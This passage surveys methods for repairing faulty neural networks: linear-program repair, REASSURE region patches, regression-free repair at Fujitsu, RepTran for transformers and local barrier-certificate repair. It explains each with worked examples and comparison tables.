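Retraining was also better than NeuRecover at reducing mistakes in general. When Tokui and colleagues targeted all kinds of mistake at once, retraining raised accuracy for all nine combinations of network and dataset in their main comparison, while NeuRecover lowered it for seven.

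### Repair as a linear program

A search for a repair may fail without showing whether one exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method either finds the smallest change to a chosen layer that corrects every given input or proves that no repair of their kind in that layer can correct them all.

Their method is easiest to explain for ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum when it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise. A weight leading into such a neuron affects both how large the output is when the neuron is on and which inputs turn it on. Because of the second effect, changing a weight can make the network's output bend suddenly, and finding the best repair exactly becomes impractical for all but tiny networks.

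Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the other copy calculates the output. The repair changes only the output copy, so the pattern of active neurons for any given input stays fixed, and the output changes in exact proportion to a change in the weights of one layer. Each requirement becomes a linear inequality, so finding the smallest change that satisfies them all is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

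They illustrate it with a small network. For inputs between 0 and 2, only two of its neurons matter, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and the output is b − a. The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose it should be between −1 and −0.8 at the first point, and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. If Δa and Δb are the changes to the weights that multiply x in the two neurons, the requirements are

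−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5·Δa ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5·Δa + 1.5·Δb ≤ 0

The smallest solution is Δa = 0.6 and Δb ≈ 1.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. The same changes would not work in the ordinary network, because neuron b would switch on at about x = 0.47 instead of x = 1, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.73, which is too high.

Separating the copies doubles the number of weights and can make the output jump. In the example, the repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, where neuron b switches on. The original network's output was −1 there, with no jump.

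The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Along a line of inputs, the output of a ReLU network changes linearly between the points where neurons switch on or off, so if both ends of a linear segment meet the requirement, everything between them does too. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair a digit classifier that failed on foggy images. They required it to keep the right label at every point on the line from a clear digit to its foggy version, which covers every thickness of fog in between.

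They then tested the classifier on other foggy digits, 19.5% of which it had originally classified correctly. The fine-tuned networks were trained on points sampled from the same lines.

| Digits used | Method | Gain on other foggy digits | Loss on clear digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provable repair, middle layer | 30.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | Fine-tuning, better settings | 27.5 points | 8.3 points |
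| 10 | Fine-tuning, worse settings | 4.2 points | 56.0 points |
| 100 | Provable repair, middle layer | 42.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, better settings | 60.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, worse settings | 37.7 points | 31.4 points |

With 10 digits, provable repair did better on both foggy and clear digits. With 100 digits, well-tuned fine-tuning gained 17 points more than provable repair on foggy digits and lost less than one point more on clear ones. Provable repair is safer when there are few failures or no time to tune the settings, but its guarantee did not make it generalise better. As with certified training, the proof covers only a stated set of inputs. The repaired network was guaranteed to classify all 100 lines correctly, but it got more than a third of the other foggy digits wrong.

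A harder test used 752 photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Provable repair corrected all of them and lowered accuracy on about 500 ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 points for fine-tuning. The 5.3-point loss came from repairing the layer that did the least damage. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose that layer using the same ordinary photographs, so the true loss is probably a little larger. For two of the ten layers they tried, the method proved that no repair existed. They could not measure generalisation because the 752 photographs had no common feature for the network to learn.

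### A patch for one region

Even the smallest change to a layer can alter the output for inputs far from the failure. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, therefore left the original weights alone. Their method, REASSURE, uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, within each of which the output is a simple weighted sum plus a constant. REASSURE finds the region that contains the failing input and adds a small patch network that is active only there and in a thin margin around it:

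repaired(x) = f(x) + max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

Here f is the original network and p is the correction. The function g equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 across the margin, and K is at least as large as the correction ever gets. The last two terms add up to p(x) where g is 1. Both terms are zero where g is 0, so the output does not change there.

In the small network above, the output is −1 for every x from 1 to 2. The smallest correction that raises it to −0.2 there is p = 0.8. With a margin of 0.1, the patch has no effect at x = 0.9 or below, and the output rises continuously from −0.9 to −0.2 between 0.9 and 1. The failure at x = 0.5 lies in another region and would need its own patch.

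Fu and Li proved that REASSURE can always find a patch. They also proved that, if the margin is thin enough, the patch does not make a neighbouring region violate a requirement it previously met.

They tested the method on an MNIST digit classifier that was originally 98.0% accurate, repairing the network to correct digits it had misclassified. The table gives its accuracy on the test digits after each repair.

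| Digits to correct | REASSURE | Retraining on all data | Fine-tuning | Provable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 78.6% | 97.1% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 67.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 81.9% | 96.1% |

REASSURE avoided the damage that fine-tuning and provable repair caused. But the misclassified digits came from the test set, so correcting 100 of its 10,000 digits raises accuracy by one point even if nothing else changes. REASSURE's gains are almost exactly what the corrected digits account for, so it seems to have helped with hardly any others. This is probably because each region is tiny in a space of 784 pixels and seldom contains a second digit. Retraining did slightly better than REASSURE with 20 and 50 digits, which suggests it corrected a few others as well.

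For larger images, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer, where the network has reduced the image to a shorter list of features. The patch may then also correct other images with similar features. But the guarantee of locality applies only to the features, so the patch may also affect pictures that look different but have similar features. When Fu and Li corrected 50 photographs this way, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. Provable repair reduced it to 68.9%. Retraining kept it at 82.1% but corrected only 48 of the 50.

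Patches also make the network larger. In a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, each repaired region added about 66 weights, so repairing all 87 faulty regions would add about 5,700 weights to the original network's roughly 3,000.

### When a local repair does generalise

A local repair can correct many other failures if they share a cause. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired another collision-avoidance network, which takes in only five numbers and sometimes broke a safety rule. They required it to follow the rule on ten flat slices through the space of possible situations. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside those slices, without breaking any of 5,466 answers that had been correct. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations, 5,250, but broke 650 of the correct answers.

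This is close to an ideal patch, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The violations were all of the same rule, in a space with few dimensions, whereas misclassified photographs rarely have so much in common.

### Repair without regressions

Customers who are used to ordinary software may expect a fix to break nothing. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to meet that standard at the technology company Fujitsu. Their network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes, and they repaired it with a simplified version of NeuRecover. Under the strictest settings, any candidate repair that broke even one of 500 previously correct classifications scored zero. They tried 66 settings and ran each ten times.

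They found repairs without regressions for pictures showing the front or back of a car, although accuracy improved only slightly. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling, but some correct answers still became wrong. They suggest this is because objects can hide a car in so many ways. When they allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, the number of repaired images fell to about zero or one, and some of the repaired networks had hardly changed.

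Even these results may be too favorable, because Nakagawa and colleagues adjusted the settings by hand and reported those that gave the fewest regressions on the test images. Testing on new images might reveal other regressions.

In the experiment, increasing the number of protected images from 500 to 1,000 led to more regressions, because the score depended on the share of protected images that stayed correct. With the setting used, each protected image that became misclassified lowered the score by 6/500 = 0.012 when there were 500, but by only 6/1,000 = 0.006 when there were 1,000.

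Small losses also add up over repeated repairs. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne on 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR10 network, one after another, and corrected 15. No successful repair caused a new error on the 200 training images used as a check. But accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers. The network had memorised its training images, so they were probably too easy a check to reveal the damage.

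### Repairing transformers

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, July 2026) extended search-based repair to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and tested it on one that classifies images. RepTran looks for neurons that are very active on the failing inputs and whose activity varies differently on failing and correct inputs. It combines this information with Arachne's two scores to choose 472 weights, then searches for better values for them.

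Across 18 kinds of mistake, RepTran had an average repair rate of 74.7% and an average break rate of 1.5% on new images. Arachne's averages were 17.1% and 0.2%. RepTran's highest repair rate was 95.2% and its highest break rate was 5.7%, but these were for different kinds of mistake.

These percentages make the side effects look smaller than they were. The repair rate covers only the targeted mistakes, and the test sets contained between 8 and 42 of each kind. In the case with the 95.2% repair rate, RepTran fixed 20 of 21 mistakes and broke about 80 correct answers. In the case with the 5.7% break rate, it fixed about 12 of 13 and broke about 490. It may also have corrected other mistakes, which neither rate counts, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less than the difference between these numbers. Such a repair could still be worthwhile if the targeted mistake is dangerous and the new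 ones are harmless.

Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with fine-tuning the same part of the network until it corrected all the given failures, but not with retraining the whole network. On average, fine-tuning had a 10% higher repair rate and a 20% higher break rate than RepTran, and took 84% less time. The higher average break rate comes largely from one kind of mistake, and fine-tuning broke fewer correct answers than RepTran in 10 of the 18 cases. Restricting which weights can change may therefore matter more than the method used to change them.

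RepTran's developers have not tested it on language models and don't know whether its search would be practical with billions of weights. Researchers already edit single facts in language models, for example with ROME, which rewrites one stored association. Repair is harder because it has to correct a whole type of mistake, including examples that nobody has found yet.

### Repairing a proof of safety

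Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, applied similar ideas to networks that control moving systems such as robots. Engineers can prove such a system safe with a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or less at every starting state.
- B is above zero at every unsafe state.
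- B(next state) ≤ λ·B(current state) at every safe state, where λ is between 0 and 1.

If B starts at zero or less, the last condition keeps it there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. But a new obstacle adds unsafe states that the certificate does not cover.

The method, published in November, draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first tries to repair only the last layer of the certificate with a linear program. If that fails, it adjusts the controller too, and if that also fails, it retrains both for the box alone. It then checks that the proof still holds when the system enters or leaves the box.

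This worked for five new obstacles in each of four simulated systems. Retraining everything finished within two hours in only three cases, and in those the local method was 3.5 to 26 times as fast, with an average of 17.3. After all five obstacles, the controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals. The guarantee also depends on sensors detecting each obstacle correctly.

Changing the certificate alone was not enough for the first obstacle in any of the four systems. Two systems also needed a change to the controller, and the other two needed local retraining. Later obstacles were usually easier because the method could start from an earlier local repair.

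The size of the box also affected whether repair succeeded and how long it took. In a simulation of a small car climbing a hill, repairing only the certificate took 11.9 seconds with the standard box. When the box was based on a 40% narrower margin around the obstacle, every stage failed, including local retraining. With a 40% wider margin, local retraining succeeded but took about 400 seconds.
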